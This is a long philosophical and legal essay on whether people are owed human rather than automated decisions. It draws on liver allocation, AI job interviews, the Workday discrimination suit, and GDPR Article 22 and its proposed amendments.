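The comparison supports Susienka only in part. A soldier has no duty of care towards the enemy, so her argument from the role of doctors and judges doesn't explain what is wrong with the weapon. The horror of a machine that kills also doesn't carry over easily to a formula for choosing whom to save. The soldier's target would live if nobody fired, and he can demand a justification from whoever decides to kill him. The patient who comes second for a liver is dying of a disease, and she can be told that someone else needed the liver more. An insurer's refusal lies in between, because the insurer often can't name another patient with a greater need.

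### Whether a committee can bear the weight

People did choose the liver formula. In November 2013 a working group began comparing ways to offer livers, to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. Its members knew that people would die under any rule and that their choice would affect who died. Perhaps they have already borne the weight that Susienka has in mind.

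She could answer that they never made a decision about Sarah Meredith. They chose a rule without knowing whom it would pass over. But this ignorance is partly a merit, because it kept them from favouring anyone they knew. A doctor has a duty of care to her own patient, so she should argue for that patient, as every other liver specialist in the country should argue for theirs. Someone who is treating none of these patients then has to rank them. A doctor's special responsibility for one patient therefore makes her a poor choice to decide between that patient and a stranger.

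She can explain where the patient stands and press for a better rule if the present one is wrong. Meredith got very little of this. According to Narayanan and colleagues, her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of the formula, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. Meredith had good reason to feel that nobody was taking her seriously, but they could have treated her much better while still leaving the ranking to the formula.

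Committee members can't claim to take responsibility for a rule if they ignore what happens to people under it. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults, and doctors and families had pressed for the change, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The liver scheme has been slower to change. Ten years passed between the patients' warning about the five-year limit and the review that recommended changing how the scheme treats age.

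An appeals process would come closer to what Susienka wants, because a person would then consider one patient's circumstances. But every successful appeal moves another patient down the list, who won't be there to argue. The same is true when doctors choose. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, describes the livers that transplant centres allocate at their own discretion as a "lifeline" for some of its patients, since doctors can use them to make up for low scores. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, and whenever one goes to a younger patient, an older patient at the same hospital misses out on it.

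### Clinicians who feel nothing

A surgeon who has been awake all night may feel nothing when she turns down a liver on a patient's behalf. A physician who reviews claims for an insurer may never meet the people whose treatment he refuses. If bearing the weight of a decision means feeling it, these clinicians don't bear it, and their patients seem no better off than if a machine had decided.

Susienka can reply that clinicians who feel nothing ought to feel something, whereas a machine never could. That gives grounds for criticising the clinicians but does not help the patient. A better reply is to ask for less feeling and more commitment. A numb surgeon can still have made up her own mind and be ready to explain her choice to the patient, just as a bored judge can still believe that a sentence is right. Strong feelings might even hinder her by leading her to favour the patient at the bedside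 over one she has never met.

On this reading, California's law protects dignity only when the clinician forms a view of the case. But the reading also brings the argument closer to one about answerability, because officials who had tested an AI and were ready to explain what it decided could claim to bear some of the weight of those decisions. Susienka would have to explain why approving a thousand decisions through a well-understood rule differs so much from approving them one at a time. Her best answer is probably that the patient wants to matter to somebody, and nobody approving a rule can have that patient in mind.

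### The patient who would have lived

Suppose that 12 of every 100 patients die within a year when doctors choose who gets each liver, and a formula would reduce this to 8. A hospital still lets doctors choose because it wants to respect its patients' dignity. Ruth, a patient the formula would have saved, dies. Her family could say that the hospital knew of a better method and rejected it so that other patients could have a human decision. If dignity is the equal worth of every person, they can fairly ask whether the hospital gave enough weight to Ruth's.

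Letting an AI decide differs from the case of the surgeon who must not kill a healthy patient to save five others, which a defender of the hospital might cite. That surgeon would take an innocent person's life, while a hospital that let an AI decide would only take away a human decision, which most patients would surely give up for a better chance of survival.

Ruth has a serious complaint, but so would a patient who died under the formula and whom the doctors would have saved. As with the invented agency, this second complaint matters most if the errors follow a pattern. If the deaths under the formula fell mostly on people under 45, the hospital would have to correct the formula before switching to it. Otherwise, saving more patients seems a good reason to switch.

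Susienka accepts that the loss of a human decision can be outweighed, so she could agree that the hospital should switch. She would add that the hospital then owes its patients something, such as a doctor who has the time to explain a low score and knows the formula well enough to do it.

### Whether technology can affect dignity at all

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, the philosophers Alejandro Tamez and John Symons distinguish intrinsic dignity, the most familiar kind, which everyone has equally and nobody can lose, from social dignity, which depends on a person's standing or role. They think technology can change only social dignity. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of an appellate judge who is walking to lunch. He offends against her dignity as a member of the community but not her dignity as a judge, because he doesn't know who she is and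 she isn't acting as one. A system whose reasoning she couldn't explain would threaten her dignity as a judge more, since part of a judge's standing comes from giving reasons.

This is less of an objection to Susienka than it seems. She agrees that nobody can lose their basic worth, but complains that other people fail to respect it. Tamez and Symons accept that this can happen. They say we arguably fail to honour the dignity of frail old people if we leave them to the care of robots, even if the robots make them more comfortable. A patient could say much the same about a machine that refuses her treatment.

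The distinction is a bigger problem for the claim that doctors lose dignity when they hand over decisions. A liver specialist who can't say why her patient hasn't been offered a liver loses some of the standing she had when patients relied on her judgement. But this is social dignity, and patients have no duty to accept worse treatment to preserve it. Tamez and Symons themselves say it might be good for some roles to lose dignity. Susienka can still object that the doctor loses more than status if she stops exercising moral judgement. That would be a real loss, but she could hardly ask Ruth to die to prevent it.

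Le Moli (2022) goes further in *AI vs Human Dignity*, arguing that the law may require human action even where people perform worse than AI. International human rights law treats dignity as a source of other rights, so a government can't justify violating dignity on grounds of efficiency. Le Moli's examples include constant video surveillance, cameras in changing rooms, and online benefit systems that shut out people who struggle with computers.

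These examples show that good performance doesn't excuse everything, but they don't show that a human has to decide. A camera in a changing room would be no less degrading if a guard watched the pictures, and many people would find it more so. A benefits office can stop excluding people by accepting paper forms, whether a person or a machine then decides their claims. Le Moli needs a further premise, about what a machine decision does to a person, to conclude that dignity requires a human decision-maker. Susienka offers one but treats the resulting objection as defeasible. Together their arguments support a law that requires human decisions even when these are slower or somewhat less accurate, but not when they lead to many more deaths.

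### What patients think, and what they can choose

Paul Formosa and colleagues tested how people react to medical decisions by humans and by AI in *Medical AI and Human Dignity* (2022). Their experiment used eight versions of a medical scenario, which varied whether a human or an AI made the decision, whether the outcome was good or bad for the patient, and whether the decision concerned a diagnosis or the allocation of scarce resources. Participants generally preferred human decision-makers and saw AI as dehumanising. They also felt better treated when the outcome was good. In diagnosis, whether they felt respected depended more on who or what made the decision than on the outcome, while in resource allocation the outcome had more effect.

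This fits the case of the liver score fairly well, since patients have mostly complained about long waits and a formula that works against them. It fits Susienka's argument less well, because one of her main examples is being refused cover for a life-saving treatment, which is closer to allocation than to diagnosis. She could reply that people can suffer disrespect without feeling it. That is true, but if most patients cared little who decided, it would be harder to justify making them wait longer or accept more errors so that a human could decide.

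In low-stakes medicine the dignity argument has little force. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can write a patient's first acne prescription without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Choosing an acne cream matters so little that it would be odd to insist that someone bear the decision. The argument would have more force if the AI began to prescribe drugs with dangerous side effects.

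Someone with acne can see a doctor instead of using AI, so Susienka's allowance for people who prefer AI is easy to apply. An insurer could offer a similar choice by letting patients either accept the software's refusal at once or wait for a clinician, although California's law doesn't let patients waive the clinician. Patients waiting for a liver can't each choose, because a single ranking has to cover everyone on the list. Granting one patient's wish for a person to decide would impose that choice on all the others.

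## AI job interviews: consent and the power of employers

Job applicants could each choose whether a person or an AI interviews them, whereas patients waiting for a liver can't individually choose who ranks them. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel gave thousands of applicants that choice in an experiment on call-centre hiring in the Philippines, and assigned thousands of others to an AI interviewer without asking them.

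### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions finds customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received about 70,000 applications for jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. It randomly assigned about 40,000 applications to an AI voice agent and 13,600 to a human recruiter. Another 13,400 applicants could choose between the two. The voice agent said it was an AI at the start of each call. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills.

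In the latest version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get a job offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive. The 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* gives the figures as shares of all applicants:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
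| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The firm judges its hiring by whether people start the job and stay for a month, and by that standard the AI outperformed its recruiters. Only 13% of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI to improve retention, and 48% had expected it to make retention worse.

Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they may have been more generous to applicants they hadn't questioned. But generosity alone should have led to worse hires, yet among people who accepted an offer, 60% of those the AI had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

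Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions after reviewing each applicant's interview and test scores, so the experiment can't show how applicants would fare or feel if software turned them down. But the recruiters were busy, with a core team of 43 handling 90% of the applications, or about 1,500 each in three months.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe interviews in which applicants submit answers to an online platform without meeting an interviewer. They note that AI is now widely used to assess these answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, found no work establishing that AI can safely make the final hiring decision.

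Applicants who answered a survey rated human and AI interviews about equally fair. Their ratings of how much the interviewer valued their time also did not differ significantly, though they found the AI less natural to talk to. Among those the AI interviewed, 3.3% felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those who spoke to a recruiter. The second figure comes from only about twenty people. Only 14% of the applicants the firm invited completed the survey, and the angriest applicants, or those who had given up on the firm, may not have responded.

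### What an applicant can waive

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they may have chosen it for its convenience, its standard format or its apparent objectivity. If the objection to an AI interviewer is that it disrespects the applicant, the applicant seems free to waive that objection. A patient can let medical students watch an examination that would otherwise invade her privacy, and two companies can agree to an AI arbitrator. It would be strange to tell an applicant who prefers an AI interview that it wrongs her.

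How the firm offered the choice may also have affected what applicants chose. When an applicant was slow to respond, the AI phoned, explained how it worked and asked whether the applicant wanted a human interviewer or the AI. Among people who applied remotely, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment site, where a recruiter asked them in person. The visitors may have had less to gain from the AI's convenience, since they were already there. But it is awkward to tell a recruiter in person that you would rather not talk to her, and it may also be awkward to ask an AI for a human interviewer.

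These applicants had agreed to let an AI question them, knowing that a person would decide, and might have refused to let it judge them. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied in features including who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal to a human. People were 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human made the decision and the AI only screened or suggested. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect.

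Many people may therefore be happy to talk to an AI as long as it doesn't make the final decision. But the two studies took place in different countries, and the Americans had no real job at stake, so these differences could also explain why the results differ.

Wang and her colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. If its only use is to correct mistakes, it should matter more when the system makes more of them. But the option of an appeal added about 16 percentage points whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. They take this as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. The evidence is suggestive at best, because even the best system in the study made many mistakes that an appeal could correct, and applicants may have doubted that a company with a 30% error rate would handle appeals any better.

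Other objections concern more people than the applicant, so the applicant can't waive them alone. The law doesn't let people agree to work for less than the minimum wage, partly because each person who did so would make it harder for others to hold out for more. Agreeing to an AI interview can also affect other applicants. In the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills). An employer who knows this can treat choosing the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant.

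Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi modelled the effects of letting applicants choose whether an AI interviews them. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants benefit if employers ignore the choice. If employers take it into account, weaker applicants are worse off than if interviewers had been assigned at random, even when everyone understands what is going on. A capable woman who picks the AI because she works during the day may then be rated lower because of the average scores of others who picked it. She can't give informed consent to the interview unless she knows whether the employer will hold her choice against her.

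That problem is about results, and an employer could solve it by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. The firm did this for remote applicants but not for those who came in person. The expressive objection is harder to deal with. Jabarian thinks today's voice AI best suits structured jobs with many applicants. If applicants to answer phones talk to software while applicants to manage them talk to a director, employers may convey that some workers aren't worth anyone's time. Even if some call-centre applicants don't mind this, they can't excuse it on behalf of those who do.

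Still, the objection is weak as long as any applicant can choose a human interviewer without hurting their chances. If nearly everyone else prefers the AI, it is hard to say whom the practice insults.

### An AI interview or no interview

The firm assigned about 40,000 of the applicants to the AI without giving them a choice. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it, yet when applicants could choose, 22% asked for a person. Most people who would have preferred a recruiter seem to have gone along with the AI anyway. Some others may have dropped out without saying they objected to the AI, since applicants were unavailable or disengaged more often when the AI called.

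Taking part in an AI interview is therefore poor evidence that someone accepts it. Similarly, about 8% of respondents in Wang and colleagues' survey doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply to employers who used it.

An employer could answer that people often agree to things they would rather avoid. Many call-centre workers dislike night shifts, but few people think that makes their agreement to work them void. An employer who advertises a job with an AI interview gives people an option they didn't have before, and they are free to ignore it.

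This answer works only if the employer may impose the condition. Suppose a recruiter told applicants that he would mock their accents during the interview, and some of them needed the work badly enough to come. Their agreement would not make the mockery acceptable, because an employer shouldn't ask people to put up with it. Whether an AI interview is more like the night shift or the mockery depends on what employers owe applicants, and an applicant's agreement can't settle that.

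How much an applicant's consent shows also depends on her alternatives. Someone who hangs up on one company's AI loses little if ten other companies will let her speak to a person. If all of them use AI, refusing to talk to it means giving up on that kind of work. An employer may reasonably say that it isn't responsible for what every other company does, but it can't then treat her agreement as proof that she is content to be interviewed by AI.

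### What an employer owes an applicant

A company that advertises a job in a call centre invites strangers to give up their time and reveal a good deal about themselves. Nobody has a right to the job, but in return the company seems to owe applicants at least a fair hearing and a decision on relevant grounds, and it should not treat them with contempt.

The AI in the Philippines interviewed many applicants more thoroughly than recruiters did. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living near enough to the office, while the AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, twice the share for recruiters. Ending early can be kind to someone who could never take the job, but recruiters with many applicants waiting also have a reason to look for a disqualifying answer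 early. But technical faults cut off 7% of the AI's interviews, and the employer owes those applicants another call.

A fair hearing also requires that what the applicant says can affect the decision. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave the interview less weight when the AI had conducted it, and relied more on the language test, even though the AI's interviews tended to be longer. This might be sensible, because a recruiter learns less from a transcript than from a conversation. But an applicant who interviews well and tests badly could object that the firm asked her to talk at length and then partly discounted what she said.

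The duty to use relevant criteria raises a question about the measure on which the AI outperformed recruiters. The firm counts a hire as a success if the worker starts and stays a month. Common reasons for quitting include other jobs, university and childcare, so software trained to maximise retention might learn to avoid parents of young children. The firm has an interest in not training people who leave, and its human recruiters also estimate how likely each applicant is to quit. But a mother who has never left a job early could object that the software had judged her on other people's cases, as could a benefit applicant flagged by a fraud model.

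It is harder to say whether using an AI interviewer shows contempt for applicants. Jabarian and Henkel's rough estimates suggest that in a low-wage country, replacing a recruiter with an AI saves about $1.18 an interview at the lowest AI price. An applicant could well think that an employer who wants her time should be willing to spend that much to have a person interview her. The parity reply has some force here, because many employers ignore applications or have someone skim each one for a few seconds. An employer who gives every applicant an AI interview may show them more regard than one who reads none of their applications.

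The state owes people more than this. A student who qualifies for a benefit is entitled to it, whereas an applicant who qualifies for a job is entitled only to be considered. A café owner can hire the waiter she gets on with best, but an official who awarded benefits on that basis would be corrupt. The state also acts in the name of the people it governs, which is part of why Lazar thinks it owes them an explanation.

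Another difference is that a job applicant can try the café next door, while a welfare claimant can't take her claim to a rival office. Applicants' ability to go elsewhere has always been a large part of the case for leaving employers alone. That case depends on employers making their decisions independently, which they may not do if they use the same AI.

### One model and many employers

Derek Mobley says he has not had that chance. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, he is a Black man over 40 who reports anxiety and depression. He is suing Workday, an American company whose software employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its AI blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

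In May 2025, federal judge Rita Lin in California provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join one applicant's age discrimination claim against Workday. She found that Workday's sorting and ranking amounted to a unified policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

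More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone who may have suffered discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability, a group that Workday says could include millions of people. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

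Workday denies being a gatekeeper. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions [the plaintiffs] challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each chooses whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs report the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

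If that is right, much of what the applicants suffered may be ordinary human neglect. An applicant who hears nothing from 100 employers can't tell whether the same model rejected her every time, 100 different recruiters did, or nobody looked at her applications.

Suppose, though, that every employer in a trade did use the same model with the same settings. A man rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply to other companies, but a model that misjudged his career would keep him out of all of them. As with the three benefits agencies that share software, the same people would be wronged each time they applied. In hiring, these mistakes might barely show in employment totals, because someone else would get each job he was wrongly denied, even though he could lose his livelihood.

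His complaint about this is about results, so someone who cares only about outcomes can accept it, as long as they care about how losses fall on particular people. As with the agencies, employers could remedy the problem without having a human decide, for example by having the AI interview a few randomly chosen applicants regardless of their scores.

Under the equal-results test, we suppose that the shared model never keeps a qualified person out of work. Its developer could still change a setting next month and shut people with career gaps out of jobs at thousands of employers. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that someone is unfree if another person can interfere with her life at will, even if that person never does. On this view, applicants have a complaint about the developer's power before the developer has misused it. They didn't choose the developer, they have no contract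 with it, and most have never heard of it.

This complaint still applies if AI makes better hiring decisions, but it is mainly about power over who gets work, whether people or machines exercise it. Employers used to circulate blacklists of union organisers, and having a human clerk keep the list did not help the workers on it. If Workday employed thousands of people to apply one rulebook to every application, it would have much the same power. The complaint is a reason to limit any one company's control over who gets work and to give applicants some way around the model. A human reader at each employer would help only if that person felt free to ignore the model's score.

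Applicants seem to care most about being able to avoid evaluation by AI. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the option of a human evaluation from the start raised the chance that people picked a system by 13 percentage points, while an independent bias audit raised it by 7. New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide that alternative. Yet an audit can help show whether a model is turning away people from a particular group, which an applicant won't learn from getting a human evaluation, even if she gets the job.

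## Article 22 of the GDPR and the proposed right to a human decision

European law goes further than New York City's rules on hiring software. It has offered something close to a right to a human decision since 1978, when France barred courts and officials from judging people's conduct on the basis of automated profiles. A European directive followed in 1995, but according to *A Right to a Human Decision*, neither law had much practical effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 is the best-known legal version of the right.

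### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and nobody at the bank sees it. Article 22 gives the applicant a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. The loan refusal qualifies, since the GDPR's examples include online recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit applications.

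The word "solely" causes the most trouble. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the article does not cover a decision if a person meaningfully reviews it and considers other factors. Huq points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful review. The reviewer might have to decide the case afresh, or only check that the software followed the correct procedure. It would be hard to say whether a benefits referee who spends five minutes on a hearing transcript before signing has meaningfully reviewed the decision.

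There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if:

1. this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article states these guarantees only for decisions based on contracts or consent, but the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include them too. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

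Article 22 gives people a right not to have a machine decide about them and a weaker right to appeal a machine's decision to a person. When an exception applies, they have only the weaker right.

### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used and how much each counted. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score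 could itself be a decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could reply that it had not decided, and the bank usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

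Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it had been unclear whether a score was a decision, and that the answer depended on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The ruling sets no percentage, so a company whose clients follow its scores four times out of five can't be sure whether Article 22 applies to it. But the ruling does mean that putting a person at the end of the process is not always enough to avoid Article 22. A vendor that ranks job applicants could itself be making decisions if European employers nearly always followed its ranking.

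Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided one, because that law covered only the use of scores and not their calculation.

The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Three years earlier, Huq had read it as letting people opt out. The difference matters because few people know they have the right, and those who do may not realise a machine has decided their case.

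### The law in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on technology. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the amendment would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, offered a compromise. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it would keep the prohibition but clarify that, under the exception for contracts, a machine decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it.

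The compromise's clarification could make it much easier for banks to rely on the exception. On a strict reading, automated lending is hardly ever necessary, because banks managed for centuries with human loan officers.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 19 November a coalition of campaigners was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). For now, the original Article 22 applies.

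The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, welfare and the courts, so that people can oversee them and override their outputs. It does not generally require a person to decide each case. Someone harmed by a decision based on such a system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Parliament approved a package of changes on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council then gave final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert records that negotiators agreed on fixed dates for the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used in a decision about them. For uses such as hiring and welfare,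 the new date is 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to have much effect before then.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform the person, let her respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A prohibition similar to the old one still applies to decisions based on sensitive data. For other decisions, the right has become a right to appeal to a person. If the Council's reading of "necessary" becomes law, the EU will move somewhat in the same direction.

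By contrast, India's Supreme Court has drafted a ban on AI decisions that would give litigants a human judge without their having to ask for one.

### Huq's four possible grounds

The CJEU explained Article 22 mainly as a protection against the risks of automated processing, such as errors and discrimination. That purpose would give no reason to object to a system that made fewer errors than people and discriminated less. Anyone who thinks the right should apply even to such a system needs another justification.

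In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq argues against such a right, though some authors cite him as a supporter, perhaps because of the title. He considers four possible grounds for the right, mostly in connection with American governments' decisions about benefits, bail and punishment, and concludes that none of them works.

Huq thinks the evidence usually shows machines making fewer mistakes than humans when both can do the task, which weakens accuracy as a reason for a right to a human decision. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that replacing judges with a model could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He sees a serious problem of equality where errors fall more heavily on one racial group, but human deciders can cause the same problem while making more errors overall.

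**Participation and reasons.** A person may want to take part in a decision about her even if this can't change the result. Huq finds little sign of this interest in existing law. American defendants may represent themselves even if a lawyer would do better, but he thinks this mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. He suspects that the wish for a human to talk to is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that today's children may grow up without it.

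Existing law is weak evidence here, because it had no reason to protect people from machine deciders before they existed. Huq also admits that he may lack a complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law earns a citizen's allegiance partly by treating her as a morally responsible equal in its proceedings. Huq doesn't find it compelling that a legitimate state must involve each person in this way. Someone who does can still defend a right to a human decision on this ground.

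Taking part can also change the result. Catherine Taylor, whom an automated check wrongly flagged, had information that the system lacked. Huq replies that a right to human review would also help people he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", who deserve to lose but appeal anyway. Reviewers can't easily tell the Catherines from the Elizabeths, and the people most likely to appeal may be the wealthiest or best informed rather than those with the best cases. He adds that human discretion often makes decisions worse. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom over sentences in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

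An invented example shows the force and limits of this reply. Suppose software refuses 200 benefit claims, 20 of them wrongly. Fifteen of those 20 people appeal, and so do 60 whom the software was right to refuse. A reviewer gets 80% of the appeals right. She corrects 12 wrongful refusals but also grants 12 claims that should have failed, so there are still 20 errors.

But they are different errors. Only eight people now go without money they are entitled to, while 12 get money they shouldn't have. Huq rightly insists that undeserved payments have a cost, since the money could have gone to someone in need. Still, losing next month's rent is usually much worse for a claimant than an undeserved payment is for everyone else, so even someone who cares only about results could favour this appeal.

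**Individual treatment.** Huq's third ground concerns how the state reaches its decision. The state might owe people a reasoned decision, or one based on facts about them rather than about a group. He replies that a system's designers supply reasons in advance. He also thinks a prediction may properly rest on what happened to other people, whether a person or a machine makes the prediction.

Huq is less sure about blame. He imagines a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue, while the owner is out and infers it from the odds. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend probably has a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depended on what was on the screen. Huq accepts that blaming someone may require evidence like the friend's, but says that governments mostly used machine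 learning for predictions.

That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now. A language model can read witness statements and judge who caused an accident, which is a finding about the past based on evidence about that particular accident. The concession gives us a reason to insist on the right sort of evidence when assigning blame, but it gives us a reason to insist on a person only if machines can't use that evidence.

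Human deciders may benefit people other than the one whose case they hear. They slow the state down, which may be good when the state is choosing whom to kill with a drone. They can also let the law develop case by case. Machines may add to the power of governments and large companies that already have the most data. Huq takes these concerns seriously but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would help much. People already have rights over their personal data, and many sign them away for small rewards. Limiting a company's power or auditing its software would address the problem more directly.

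### A well-calibrated decision, a better decision and a duty to automate

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's use of the term also requires that the system not be trained on flawed data, that it meet the common standards of its industry, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. The industry standard is a weak point, because a whole industry can perform badly.

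Taylor would have a claim under this right if the background check was badly made, but she might have none if it was well made and still got her case wrong. Huq says so fairly plainly, comparing her to a defendant wrongly convicted after a fair trial. But convicted defendants can usually appeal, and few people would think that the general reliability of courts is a good reason to stop them from doing so.

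Cary Coglianese's right to a better decision is more neutral about who decides, favouring whichever of people or machines does better by the relevant standard. But when the invented agency switched from staff to AI, ten people got a wrong decision where they would have got a right one. They did not get a better decision, so the right must be to a better *method* of deciding. It is reasonable to want this from an agency, but it gives each person less than the name suggests. It also needs a standard that people accept, which is available for spotting errors in payslips but much harder to find for prison sentences.

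The law professor Orly Lobel thinks law and policy have focused too much on the harms of AI and too little on the harms of not using it. She argues for a duty to automate where AI does better. On this view, an agency that keeps using human staff instead of AI out of caution may be wronging the people it serves. Flint seems to be a clear case. The city gave up its best method of finding lead pipes, and residents who kept drinking from them as a result had a strong complaint.

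The Flint example is less relevant to a right to a human decision than Huq's use of it suggests. The tool predicted what pipes were made of and did not judge the residents, so nobody's dignity required a human to make the prediction. A duty to automate is most convincing for decisions like this one, which affect people without evaluating them. When the decision is whether someone committed fraud, there may be a reason to keep a human decision-maker despite the gain in accuracy.

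### The case for a human decision

The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi criticise what they call the "awful humans" argument, which holds that human decisions are so bad that handing them to machines must be an improvement. They reply that machines decide differently from people, often still with prejudice, and tend to give too much weight to whatever can be counted. Decisions about people also involve moral and emotional considerations that Solove and Matsumi think machines may never be able to handle. Some of the traits that make people unreliable, such as sympathy, also make them good at handling these considerations.

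Part of this criticism concerns results, and it applies better to credit scores than to language models. But they are right that showing that human judgement is bad is only half of an argument for replacing it. The parity reply has the same limit, since it shows that a rushed official and a machine share a fault but not which of them should decide. Their point about sympathy is harder to assess. Sympathy may have led federal judges astray in the war-crimes appeal, but it might also help an official notice that a deadline is cruel.

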